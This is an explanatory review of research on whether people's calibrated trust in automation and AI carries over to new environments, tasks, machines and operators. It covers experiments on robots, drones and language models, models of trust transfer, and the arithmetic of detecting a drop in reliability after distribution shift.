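# Whether calibrated trust in a machine carries over to new environments, machines and team members

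## What it means for trust to carry over

Trust in automation is a field of psychology and engineering that studies how far people depend on machines that sometimes fail, such as autopilots, alarms, navigation systems, robots and AI systems that learn from data. Its researchers call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. People usually calibrate their trust by working with one machine on one kind of task until they know roughly when they can leave it alone. Later they may use the machine somewhere else, add a second machine, accept a software update, or hand the job over to a colleague.

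*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes ensuring that trust carries over as among the hardest problems facing the US military's plans to team soldiers with intelligent machines. A system may earn its operators' trust in a predictable, fixed environment, but that trust may not hold when the environment keeps changing or when different machines or new people join the team.

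### Where the problem comes from

Konaev and colleagues cite two earlier works for it. One is the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon. The Board names six barriers to trust in autonomous systems, including machines that learn. Experience changes what such machines can do, so the tests they passed before deployment no longer cover all their behavior, and the Board wants testing to continue for as long as they are in use. It also expects trustworthiness to vary with context, and asks for indicators that let operators judge during a mission whether a machine is still inside its "envelope of competence". The Board warns that a machine that keeps learning may come to behave in ways its human teammates don't expect, but in its chapter on trust it doesn't go further into what happens to trust already formed.

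The other source is Ilachinski (2017), *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a report for the research organisation CNA. Ilachinski went through the Board's six barriers and, under learning machines, asked nearly the present question: how does trust "earned" in a fixed environment translate to other environments, or to other machines as new team members? Konaev and colleagues added new people to the question, because age, culture, stress, past experience and organisational habits all shape trust, and because an Army study had found that groups of people reacted differently to the same driving automation. None of the three works tested the question. All three also tie it to machines that learn, but it applies more widely, because a machine that never changes can still be used in conditions where its operator has never seen it work.

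### Trust, reliance and calibration

The most common definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which treats trust as an attitude. It is a person's expectation that a machine will help achieve their goal when the outcome is uncertain and failure could harm them. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting advice or leaving the machine in control. Lee and See connect the two using a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance if circumstances allow.

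A machine's reliability is how often it does a given task correctly under given conditions. Overtrust is trusting the machine more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust is trusting it less. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. They illustrate undertrust with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

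Two further properties in their account matter once conditions change. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A person with poor resolution trusts an excellent machine about as much as a mediocre one. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the machine or to current circumstances. A fixed environment doesn't test either property. Someone who would expect any machine to be right 95% of the time looks perfectly calibrated when working with one that is. Only a change of conditions will distinguish that person from an operator who has learned where the machine fails.

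Whether trust carries over also depends on what it is based on. Lee and See distinguish a machine's performance (its record), its process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and its purpose (what its designers intended it to do). The record shows how well the machine worked in the conditions where it was used. An operator who also knows that a sensor finds vehicles by their heat can work out that a hot afternoon in the desert will impair it, before seeing it make an error there.

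Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 experiments from 101 papers in *Trust in automation* and divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust, which varies with age, personality and culture. Situational trust depends on present circumstances, such as stress or a second task competing for attention. Learned trust comes from experience with machines. Practice under steady conditions mostly changes learned trust. When an operator takes a familiar machine to a new place, their dispositional and learned trust carry over, but their situational trust changes. A new operator gets only as much of their predecessor's learned trust as the predecessor passes on through training or conversation.

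In practice, the layers act together. Konaev and colleagues see all three at work in the overtrust behind a friendly-fire shootdown by a Patriot missile battery in 2003. People with a trusting disposition do not necessarily overtrust machines. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using, though this still needs to be investigated.

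Well after Lee and See wrote, it was still unclear how far trust in a machine depends on the field in which it is used. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, observed that the leading models gave reason to expect trust to differ between fields, but that earlier experiments with consumer technology or with intended users had not compared fields within a single study.

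### How researchers measure trust

Most studies measure trust through questionnaires or behaviour. Questionnaires ask participants to rate statements such as "I trust the agent". Behavioural measures record how often participants use an aid, or how often they change their judgement when it disagrees. Some laboratories also record bodily signals such as skin conductance. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn and colleagues (2021) point out that behavioural measures can capture every decision as it happens with little disturbance to the task. They also warn that reliance can be wholly passive. Handing a task to a machine is a deliberate choice, so it is a stronger sign of trust than not interfering.

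The trust people report in a machine can differ from how much they rely on it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites two experiments that found this. In one, by Wiegmann and colleagues, people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match their use of it. In the other, Schmitt and colleagues gave people a chatbot to help with comprehension questions and found so wide a gap between reported trust and behaviour that they coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

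Lee and See's chain explains much of the paradox. A person may trust a machine but not use it because they have no time to switch it on, setting it up takes more effort than it saves, or they have more confidence in their own skill. People may also act on a machine's output without trusting it much. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight simulator experiment in which all 25 pilots shut down an engine after a false fire alert, although every other instrument read normal. The simulated aircraft was a Boeing 747, which can fly safely after losing an engine, whereas ignoring a real fire could be catastrophic. A pilot who gave the alert only modest credence would therefore have done the same. Konaev and colleagues acknowledge this and say a single-engine jet would have made a better test, but they still interpret the unanimity as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's cues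 over other evidence.

*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) makes the more general point that two people may both accept a machine's advice even though one has high regard for it and the other has low regard. Questionnaires are also flawed, because many of them mix items about trust as an attitude with items about willingness to act. The usual advice, repeated in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), is to use questionnaires and behavioural measures together. In research on transfer, an experimenter who uses only questionnaires may find that trust carried over to a new machine without noticing that reliance did not, or may miss a change in reliance that participants did not report.

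### Transfer of trust and transfer of calibration

A machine's reliability depends on its task, its surroundings, its version, and its operator, who decides what inputs to give it and when to step in. Konaev and colleagues note that the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations but did much worse with people who behaved unexpectedly, such as jaywalkers. An operator who practises in a fixed environment learns how much to trust the machine under one combination of these factors. If any of them changes, the machine's reliability may change, and trust in it may also change for unrelated reasons.

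*Transfer of trust* occurs when experience of one case changes someone's trust in another. *Transfer of calibration* also requires the resulting trust to be correct in the new case.

Take an invented example. A machine is right 95% of the time in training and 70% of the time in the field. Its operator learned in training to expect 95%, and still expects 95% in the field. Trust has transferred perfectly, and calibration is gone. For anyone who was calibrated to begin with, the arithmetic is simple:

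error in the new place = change in trust − change in reliability

Here trust stayed at 95% while reliability fell from 95% to 70%, so the operator overtrusts the machine by 25 points. Suppose the same operator, working alone, is right 80% of the time in both training and the field. Leaving decisions to the machine made sense in training but no longer does in the field, though an operator who expects 95% reliability will keep doing it. Over 200 decisions, that operator expects 10 errors and gets 60, compared with 40 when working alone. A partial correction may not help. If some bad experiences lower trust to 85%, the operator's estimate is more accurate but still above 80%, so the operator still leaves decisions to the machine.

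Trust can also fall too low in a new environment. Suppose the machine is still right 95% of the time, but the place is strange and the stakes are higher, so the operator's trust drops to 70%. The operator takes over and makes 40 errors in 200 decisions, where the machine would have made 10. This kind of undertrust is easy to overlook because it leaves no wreckage for investigators to examine.

If a machine's reliability falls to 70% in a new setting, the best available result for safety is that the operator's trust falls to 70% too. A study that measured only whether trust stayed the same in the new setting would record this as a failure to transfer.

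Evidence about transfer can therefore be sound without settling the safety question. Lee and See report a study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. They also report Zuboff's fieldwork in computerised factories, where operators with earlier exposure to computer systems were more accepting of the new ones. Both findings fit the idea that experience in one setting raises trust in another, although pilots and students differ in more than their experience of automation. Greater trust alone does not show which group's trust better matched the machine's actual reliability.

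Percentages also make the comparison look easier than it is. Ilachinski argues that there is no absolute measure of trust and that researchers can only describe how much it has changed from an earlier level. Many experiments ask participants to rate their trust, but a five on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. These ratings can show that good experience with one machine raised trust in another. To learn whether trust rose to the right level, an experimenter has to know the second machine's reliability and ask about trust in comparable terms, such as how many of the machine's next hundred answers the participant expects to be right.

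### Building trust into the system

Engineers have tried to secure suitable trust through design. Konaev and colleagues call this "building trust into the system". Developers write features that support trust into the original requirements, implement them, and certify them through testing. The features include transparency, explanations, auditable records, reliability and robustness. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a supply convoy that mixes crewed and uncrewed trucks. A soldier in a crewed truck needs to know what the automation will do if it meets an obstacle, so the designers enable it to answer what-if queries in terms the soldier understands.

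Konaev and colleagues call this work necessary but not sufficient, and find it hard to imagine operators trusting a system without it. Trust, in Ilachinski's words, is "not an innate trait" of a system; it depends on how a particular operator experiences the system's behaviour. Features that produce suitable trust in a team's current members may therefore not do so in its next ones, and CSET gives the same warning about different mission environments in a companion article. Certification has a similar limit. Ilachinski notes that existing military test practice covers closed, scripted environments. Roff and Danks, whom Konaev and colleagues cite, add that a machine that keeps learning may lose its operators' trust by changing in ways they do not understand.

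The design approach partly addresses this. If engineers can keep a machine equally reliable in every setting where it will be used, an operator's calibrated trust will still be correct when it carries over unchanged. In that sense, robustness is the most direct way to make calibration transfer. But it works only in settings the engineers have foreseen, and it doesn't help an operator who, in a new setting, stops trusting a machine that still works.

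Explanations and displays are harder to judge, partly because studies of them often measure only trust. Konaev and colleagues describe an experiment with a robotic mule that accompanied soldiers in a simulated environment. Participants' trust fell when the mule made errors, and displaying information to make it more transparent did not reduce the drop. They take this as a hint that reliability may matter more than transparency. But calibration may require trust to fall after errors, and a display that prevented the drop could have done harm.

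Similar complaints come from outside American defence research. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) find in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* that official guidelines for trustworthy AI mainly set requirements for developers and providers, with too little attention to how users come to trust a system. RUSI, a British defence institute, says in a paper on military command that the hardest part of the problem lies in the organisation around the operator.

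CSET also tried to gauge how much American defence research dealt with trust directly. Konaev and colleagues searched the public budget documents of the Army, Navy, Air Force and the research agency DARPA for the 2020 fiscal year. They found the word "trust" in 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy (2.3%) and in 11 of 287 related to AI (3.8%). The count is rough and covers only one budget year. They acknowledge that many other descriptions mention reliability, robustness or explainability, all of which bear on trust, and that classified work would not show up. The Air Force's basic research office, AFOSR (2023), later released a report on a project on the factors that affect trust calibration. The Pentagon therefore does fund such work, but the project doesn't show whether its share of the research budget has grown.

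## From one task to another

A person who has watched a machine do one task, and must decide whether to let it do a different one, has to infer from the first task how well it will do the second. People mostly judge this by how similar the two tasks look and how hard each one seems. Their guess is only as reliable as the assumption that tasks that seem similar or hard to them are also similar or hard for the machine.

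### A household robot and a simulated car

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied 32 people recruited on a university campus to test how trust spreads between tasks. In the household part of the experiment, a real Fetch robot, a mobile machine with one arm, picked up objects such as an apple or a lemon and moved around a room. In the driving part, a self-driving car parked, merged and crossed junctions in a virtual-reality simulation. No task appeared in both parts, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether trust transfers between different devices.

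Each part had twelve tasks. Participants first sorted them into four groups by category (picking up objects or navigating, for example) and difficulty. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the robot to succeed at three of the tasks. Next they watched the robot attempt two tasks from a single group, and it either succeeded at both or failed at both. Finally they rated the same three tasks again. One of the three came from the same group as the tasks they had watched, one shared only their category, and one shared only their difficulty. The failures were mild: the robot missed the object or went to the wrong place, and the car stopped short of the parking space or drove off the road and halted.

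The main measure was *trust distance*, the gap between a person's rating for the task they had watched and for one they had not. For the household robot, it averaged 0.28 points within a category and 1.78 across categories. Someone who had just seen the robot pick up a bottle trusted it almost equally with a can, but judged its ability to cross the room separately. Driving showed the same pattern. Ratings also changed more between the two rounds for tasks in the watched category than for tasks outside it, so ratings within a category were close not only because people had rated similar tasks alike from the start.

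Soh and colleagues also report that trust spread to dissimilar tasks, though less. Their evidence is that the average change in ratings for the other category was significantly above zero. This is weaker than it sounds, because they define change as an absolute difference, which can't be negative. If people's ratings varied randomly by a point between the two rounds, the average would be above zero without any transfer. The comparison between categories does not have this problem, provided the random variation is about equal in both.

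In the driving part, people who had seen the car succeed extended their trust much more to easier tasks than to harder ones. The trust distance was 1.25 points when the new task was easier than the watched one and 2.43 points when it was harder. The household means, as printed, are 2.0 points for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, the reverse of what Soh and colleagues conclude from them. The two numbers were probably swapped. The journal version, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2020), repeats them, but its chart caption and Soh's plain-language summary for his laboratory, CLeAR NUS, both match the direction of the driving result. Only about half of the participants saw successes, so the comparison in each part rests on about sixteen people.

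Soh and colleagues expected failure at an easy task to damage trust in hard tasks more than failure at a hard task would damage trust in easy ones. The ratings were in that direction, but the result was not statistically significant.

They also gave participants a standard questionnaire about their overall trust in the robot. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as the ones participants had watched. For tasks in the other category, the correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6. A general trust score taken after training is therefore a poor predictor of how much an operator will trust the machine with a different kind of work.

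Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024) did not find such regular behaviour in *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*. In their three experiments, a robot did a task in one environment and people predicted its performance at another task in a different environment. Individual judgements varied so much that no systematic transfer appeared, and the researchers conclude that transfer depends on each person's background and not on the tasks. These results may be compatible with Soh's, because Soh's participants sorted the tasks themselves, agreed closely on how to sort them, and stayed in one setting, whereas Law and colleagues changed the environment along with the task.

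Soh and colleagues measured whether trust carried over from one task to another, but not whether the trust that carried over was correct. They couldn't have measured that, because they had programmed every success and failure in advance. The robot had no true success rate at picking up a lemon to compare with anyone's rating.

### Trust as a function over tasks

Most earlier computer models of trust represented a person's trust as a single number that rose when the machine succeeded and fell when it failed. Soh and colleagues replaced the number with a function that takes a description of any task and returns how much the person trusts the robot to do it. One of their versions uses a *Gaussian process*, a standard statistical tool for learning an unknown function from a few observations. This version assumes that people reason about a robot's abilities by Bayes' rule, the rule for revising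 a probability given new evidence.

The model gives each task a hidden score for the robot's ability at it. The person doesn't know the scores but has an expectation and some uncertainty about each. The cumulative normal curve, written Φ, converts a score into a probability of success. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and the probability approaches 1 as the score rises.

Similarity enters through a map on which each task is a point. Soh and colleagues placed the tasks using the words in their descriptions, and fitted the map so that it best explained the participants' ratings. If *d* is the distance between two tasks on the map, their similarity is

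*s* = exp(−*d*²)

which is 1 for identical tasks and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The model treats *s* as the correlation between the two hidden scores. When the person sees the robot succeed or fail, they revise the score of the watched task, and every other score moves with it in proportion to its similarity.

A simplified version can be worked by hand. Suppose that the person expects a score of 0 on every task, with a variance of 1, and that an outcome (+1 for success, −1 for failure) is a reading of the score with random Gaussian noise, also of variance 1. After one outcome,

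new expected score = old expected score + *s* × (outcome − expected score on the watched task) ÷ 2

remaining variance = 1 − *s*² ÷ 2

trust = Φ(new expected score ÷ √(remaining variance + 1))

The 2 in the first two lines is the prior variance plus the noise variance. Before the person has seen anything, trust is 0.50 on every task. One success raises it to about 0.66 on the same task. On a task with similarity 0.8, the expected score becomes 0.4 and trust rises to 0.62. On a task with similarity 0.1, trust rises only to 0.51. This pattern resembles the experimental results, in which trust changed a good deal within a category and little outside it.

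As it stands, this model can't reproduce the effect of difficulty. Similarity is symmetric, so a success at either task would raise trust in the other equally. Soh and colleagues therefore let the starting expectations differ. Suppose that a person expects +0.5 on an easy task and −0.5 on a hard one, and that the similarity between the tasks is 0.8. Trust then starts at 0.64 for the easy task and 0.36 for the hard one. A success at the hard task is a surprise of 1.5 and raises trust in the easy task from 0.64 to 0.80. A success at the easy task is a surprise of only 0.5 and raises trust in the hard task from 0.36 to 0.41. By the same arithmetic, a failure at the easy task lowers trust in the hard one more than a failure at the hard task lowers trust in the easy one. The experiment's results suggested this effect but did not establish it.

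The full model is harder to compute because each outcome is a success or failure rather than a noisy score, so the exact update no longer has a simple form. Soh and colleagues approximate the result of each update with the nearest Gaussian process. They tried two ways of including task difficulty in the model. One made the starting expectation a linear function of the task's description. The other, which predicted better, seeded the model with imaginary past successes and failures, as if the person had already met similar robots.

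They also built a neural version without Bayes' rule. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, compresses everything the person has watched into a list of numbers, then combines that list with the position of the new task to give a trust value. Because the network learns from data how trust changes, it can fit irrational habits, but it is harder to interpret. A hybrid version keeps the Bayesian update and adds a correction from a small neural network.

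To test the models on unseen tasks, Soh and colleagues trained each model on the ratings from eleven tasks and had it predict trust on the twelfth, leaving out each task in turn. The table gives the average error in predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Household | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Neural | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Gaussian process with imaginary past outcomes | 0.164 | 0.186 |
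| Gaussian process without difficulty | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| One trust score for all tasks | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Trust that never changes | 0.273 | 0.284 |

An error of 0.156 is a little under one point on the seven-point rating scale. The hybrid beat the neural model by about the size of the statistical uncertainty, but both clearly beat the single trust score. The hybrid's correction term was sometimes large when the Bayesian step was close to zero, so Soh and colleagues conclude that people don't revise trust purely by Bayes' rule. However, the "unseen" tasks were not very different from the training tasks. With the lemon removed, for example, the training data still included five other objects for the robot to pick up.

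### Ability and aims

All of these models treat trust as a belief about what the robot can do. People also form a view of what it is trying to do, and the two don't always go together. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, with 400 people and a simulated drone. The drone first searched for targets, choosing between two places that differed in weather and number of targets. Its ability was either high or low, and it was either a risk-taker or cautious. Before each of five searches, participants could give up points to take over the controls, and they saw how each search turned out.

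Participants then encountered two new jobs for the drone, mapping and fire-fighting. Mapping needed the same skill as searching, taking photographs in bad weather, but involved a choice between accuracy and coverage instead of a choice about risk. Fire-fighting needed a new skill but again involved a choice about risk. In the half of the sample who knew the drone was a robot, estimates of its ability shifted less between searching and mapping (0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1) than between searching and fire-fighting (0.17). Estimates of its taste for risk shifted more for mapping (0.22) than for fire-fighting (0.16). Each belief carried over better to the job where it was relevant. The differences are statistically significant but small, and much of each belief also carried over to the other job.

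The distinction matters more for reliance. A model combining overall trust with perceived ability and perceived attitude to risk predicted decisions to delegate better than overall trust alone. Participants who preferred the riskier option delegated more readily to a drone they thought shared that preference. Two operators with identical trust ratings may therefore delegate different tasks.

The drone experiment also shows how a record of success can give a false idea of ability. The weak drone never succeeded in rain or storms, but its cautious version often succeeded because it tended to choose the safer place. Afterwards, 22.5% of people paired with it described it as highly capable and cautious, compared with 52.5% of those who believed that another player was choosing its destinations. An operator who made this mistake and then assigned the drone to a job with no safe option would badly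 overtrust it. Xie and colleagues did not observe this happening. They showed no outcomes for mapping or fire-fighting and never defined the drone's ability at either, so the later ratings can't be judged right or wrong.

People can also misjudge an AI system's preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's.

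### Tasks that are alike only to people

A Gaussian process of this kind describes how trust moves from one task to another. The resulting trust is correct only if tasks that seem similar to the person are also similar for the machine, so that success at one makes success at the other more likely. In the worked example, a success raised trust in a similar-looking task from 0.50 to 0.62. If the machine's results on the two tasks are unrelated, trust should have stayed at 0.50. Soh and colleagues met a version of this problem in their own software, which based the similarity of tasks on words. After the robot had steered around some obstacles, the model assigned a trust of 0.83 to the task "Navigate to the moon".

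It is often reasonable to assume that a robot arm that can do one task can also do a similar one. An arm that can grip a bottle can usually grip a can, for obvious reasons. Language models are a harder case, because a single model takes on thousands of kinds of task and can fail at tasks that people find easier than the ones it does well.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected the first large set of such inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey gathered 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't revise at all, since an answer about a television comedy, for instance, has little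 bearing on arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore weighted the main survey towards pairs likely to prompt a revision. In a statistical model fitted to the results, the chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

They also showed that people can get worse results from a better system. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is more elementary. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees its strengths may reasonably conclude that it can do all of mathematics. If that user gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong, while a user who gives the weaker model only arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

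Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models on how well people's inferences matched the models' actual answers. The score is higher when people believe answers that turn out right and doubt answers that turn out wrong, and it gives more weight to doubt as the stakes rise. For a user who would rely on a model when it seemed more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. For a user who demanded 99%, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a far smaller model, scored best, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues interpret this as false confidence in the larger models. However, the reversal is slight, and the calculation used 500 sampled question pairs and a statistical imitation of people's beliefs, not decisions that people made. All eight models are now obsolete, but some of their individual failures are still instructive. For example, Llama-2 correctly tracked which player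 held which position in a football match, then got an almost identically worded puzzle wrong.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that this pattern arises because people project human difficulty onto the machine. People assume that a system has a general level of ability and that tasks humans find harder require more of it. They therefore see failure at an easy task as proof of incompetence and success at a hard one as proof of brilliance. If people think of mathematics and literature as separate abilities, this also explains why many pairs of questions changed nobody's mind.

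Dreyfuss and Raux studied how people predict ChatGPT 3.5's performance on school mathematics problems. It answered 82% of 414 problems correctly, against 67% for people, and its success was not correlated with how many people got a problem right. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people found harder. Their predictions fell with difficulty about half as steeply as when they predicted another person's answers, but should not have fallen at all. When they later revised their predictions, the changes also depended on how hard people found the problems.

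A further experiment measured how often this leads to worse decisions. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and learned after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both sets of problems, while people were right 78% of the time on one set and 23% on the other. The best policy was to give the first set to people and the second to the AI, which succeeds 72% of the time on average, compared with 66% for giving everything to the AI. Yet when the AI had a name and appeared to type its replies, 34% of participants ended up giving it both sets. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a plain "black box", 15% did, and the share who divided the work correctly was 73% instead of 55%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, but unlike in Soh's experiment, the success rates were known, so the decisions had a right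 answer. Many people still missed it after 60 rounds of feedback.

Projection can also produce undertrust. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were understandable misreadings and others were bizarre. If a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, an understandable mistake would be to explain where to install the seat, and a bizarre one would be to discuss baby food. After seeing bizarre mistakes, 39% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, and how odd a mistake looks to a person is poor evidence of how often a chatbot makes mistakes.

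*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

Researchers now call this unevenness the "jagged frontier" of AI. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes its economic consequences. A system may have high average accuracy and still be hard to use well, because a small change in wording can turn a correct answer into a confidently stated error, and users can't tell in advance where the system is reliable. On this account, a system's value depends partly on whether people can learn its limits, and a higher average score may not help them do so.

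It is less certain that people react badly to unevenness itself. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not significant. Expectations reported on a questionnaire fell slightly more after easy errors, which is another case where ratings and reliance did not match.

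Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends on how clearly a user can see where a tool fails, and that a strange pattern does little harm if it is easy to spot. The pattern in their study was easy to spot because the diagrams came in order of difficulty. Average bids also can't be used to tell whether people learned the pattern, because someone who realised that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, which might leave the average unchanged. Overall, people seem to have reacted weakly to the tool's record. A participant who took the success rates at face value and didn't mind risk would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents, but the actual fall was 6 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill.

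*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) came closest to measuring calibration as people moved between tasks. In the study, 240 people used the same simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants completed ten trials of each task, saw the correct answer every time, and repeatedly estimated how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial.

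Participants' beliefs about the AI partly carried over from one job to the next. For every 10 points higher a person's belief was at the end of one job, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Some of this could reflect people who give high numbers to everything, although Biswas and colleagues allowed for stable differences between participants. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous job also predicted the next starting belief, but only when the analysis left out the person's belief at the end of that previous job. Because the order of the jobs was random, this is better evidence that experience itself carried over. Within each job, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required given their own stated expectations. Their decisions to hand over a trial followed these beliefs.

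Some carry-over is justified if a system's abilities are correlated, because doing well at one task is then some evidence about the next. The right amount depends on how strong the correlation is. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as an error, arguing that a rational user would reset for an unrelated task, which is too strict as a general rule. Their experiment, though, fixed the three accuracies without regard to any such correlation, so there the inherited belief could only be right by luck. If two people started trip planning, where the AI is right 60% of the time, one might have just come from the picture questions believing that it is right 80% of the time, and the other from grammar believing 40%. Their trust would start about 12 points apart, and the gap would close slowly because both would revise at half the proper rate.

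## When the surroundings change

An operator's trust in a machine can become miscalibrated even when the machine and the job stay the same. A change in the weather, the patients or the enemy can cause the machine to make more errors, or different ones. To correct their trust, the operator has to see those errors, recognise that they are more than bad luck, and start using the machine differently. Recognising the change takes longer than most people would guess, even for someone who reasons perfectly.

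### Distribution shift

Developers train a machine-learning system on a collection of past cases and usually test it on other cases from the same collection, so the success rate they report applies to cases of that kind. *Distribution shift* is a difference between those cases and the ones the system now handles.

A hypothetical model reads chest scans. It flags 90% of the patients who have a certain disease and clears 95% of those who don't. Its developers trained and tested it at a specialist clinic, where one patient in five has the disease. A general hospital then uses it to screen patients, of whom only one in fifty has the disease. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in each place.

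| | Specialist clinic | General hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 180 of 220 (82%) | 18 of 67 (27%) |
| Correct clearances | 760 of 780 (97.4%) | 931 of 933 (99.8%) |
| Correct answers overall | 94.0% | 94.9% |

A doctor who trained at the clinic has learned that a flag is right about four times in five. At the hospital, a flag is right only slightly more than one time in four, while a clearance is slightly more likely to be right than before. The overall success rate goes up, so a hospital that monitored only that figure would miss the problem. Lee and See's idea of specificity matters here because a single trust score for the whole model can't be correct when trust in its flags should fall and trust in its clearances should rise.

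Only the mix of patients changed in this example. A new scanner could also change the images, so that healthy lungs look brighter than any in the training data. Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how people rely on machine-learning models under this kind of shift. The right answer can also change while the images look the same, for instance if a new infection leaves marks that used to indicate the old disease.

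These differences affect how early anyone can notice a change. Software can pick out unfamiliar images before the model makes an error. Park et al. (2021) turned a measure of unfamiliarity into a confidence score for users of health applications in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*. But if familiar images now mean something different, people can detect the change only from patients' outcomes.

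### How many cases it takes to notice

Suppose a machine's reliability falls from 95% to 85% in a new place, and its operator learns the true outcome of every case. The operator has to judge whether the machine has got worse or its errors are due to chance. An error is three times as likely at 85% reliability as at 95% (0.15 ÷ 0.05), and a correct answer is 0.895 times as likely (0.85 ÷ 0.95). The operator can measure the strength of the evidence for a fall by multiplying these factors together, one for each case.

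Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying. If reliability really is 85%, the average case adds

0.15 × ln(0.15 ÷ 0.05) + 0.85 × ln(0.85 ÷ 0.95) = 0.165 − 0.095 = 0.070

This number is the *expected log-likelihood ratio* per case. Suppose the operator wants evidence of 20 to 1, meaning that the observed run of outcomes is 20 times as likely at 85% as at 95%. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, and 3.0 ÷ 0.070 gives about 43 cases. For a fall from 99% to 97%, each case adds only 0.0132 on average, so the operator needs about 228 cases. The error rate triples in both examples, but errors are rarer in the second, so evidence accumulates more slowly.

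Few operators learn the outcome of every case. An operator who learns one outcome in ten has to wait ten times as long to learn as many, and the machine goes on making errors in the meantime.

| Fall in reliability | Checked cases needed | Cases handled if one in ten is checked | Errors in that time | Errors at the old reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 43 | 430 | 64 | 21 |
| 99% to 97% | 228 | 2,280 | 68 | 23 |

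The smaller fall in reliability does about as much damage as the larger one before the operator can be reasonably sure it has happened. A highly reliable machine is therefore not much safer in this respect, because its decline takes longer to detect.

The counts are averages, and the actual number of cases needed can vary widely by chance. Three errors in a row are enough, since together they give 27-to-1 evidence that the machine has changed, while about ten correct answers cancel out one error. An operator could act on weaker evidence, but one who settled for 3 to 1 might abandon the machine after a single error, and a machine that is still 95% reliable makes an error in about one case in twenty. With the 20-to-1 standard, the chance of ever wrongly concluding that an unchanged machine has changed is at most 5%.

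Real operators will usually need more cases than this, because the calculation assumes that they know both success rates, know when the change may have happened and remember every outcome. An operator who gives each outcome half its proper weight, as people roughly did in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, needs about 85 checked cases instead of 43. Operators who start out confident in the machine need more still. If an operator initially saw a 1% chance of such a fall, evidence favoring it by 20 to 1 raises that only to about 17%.

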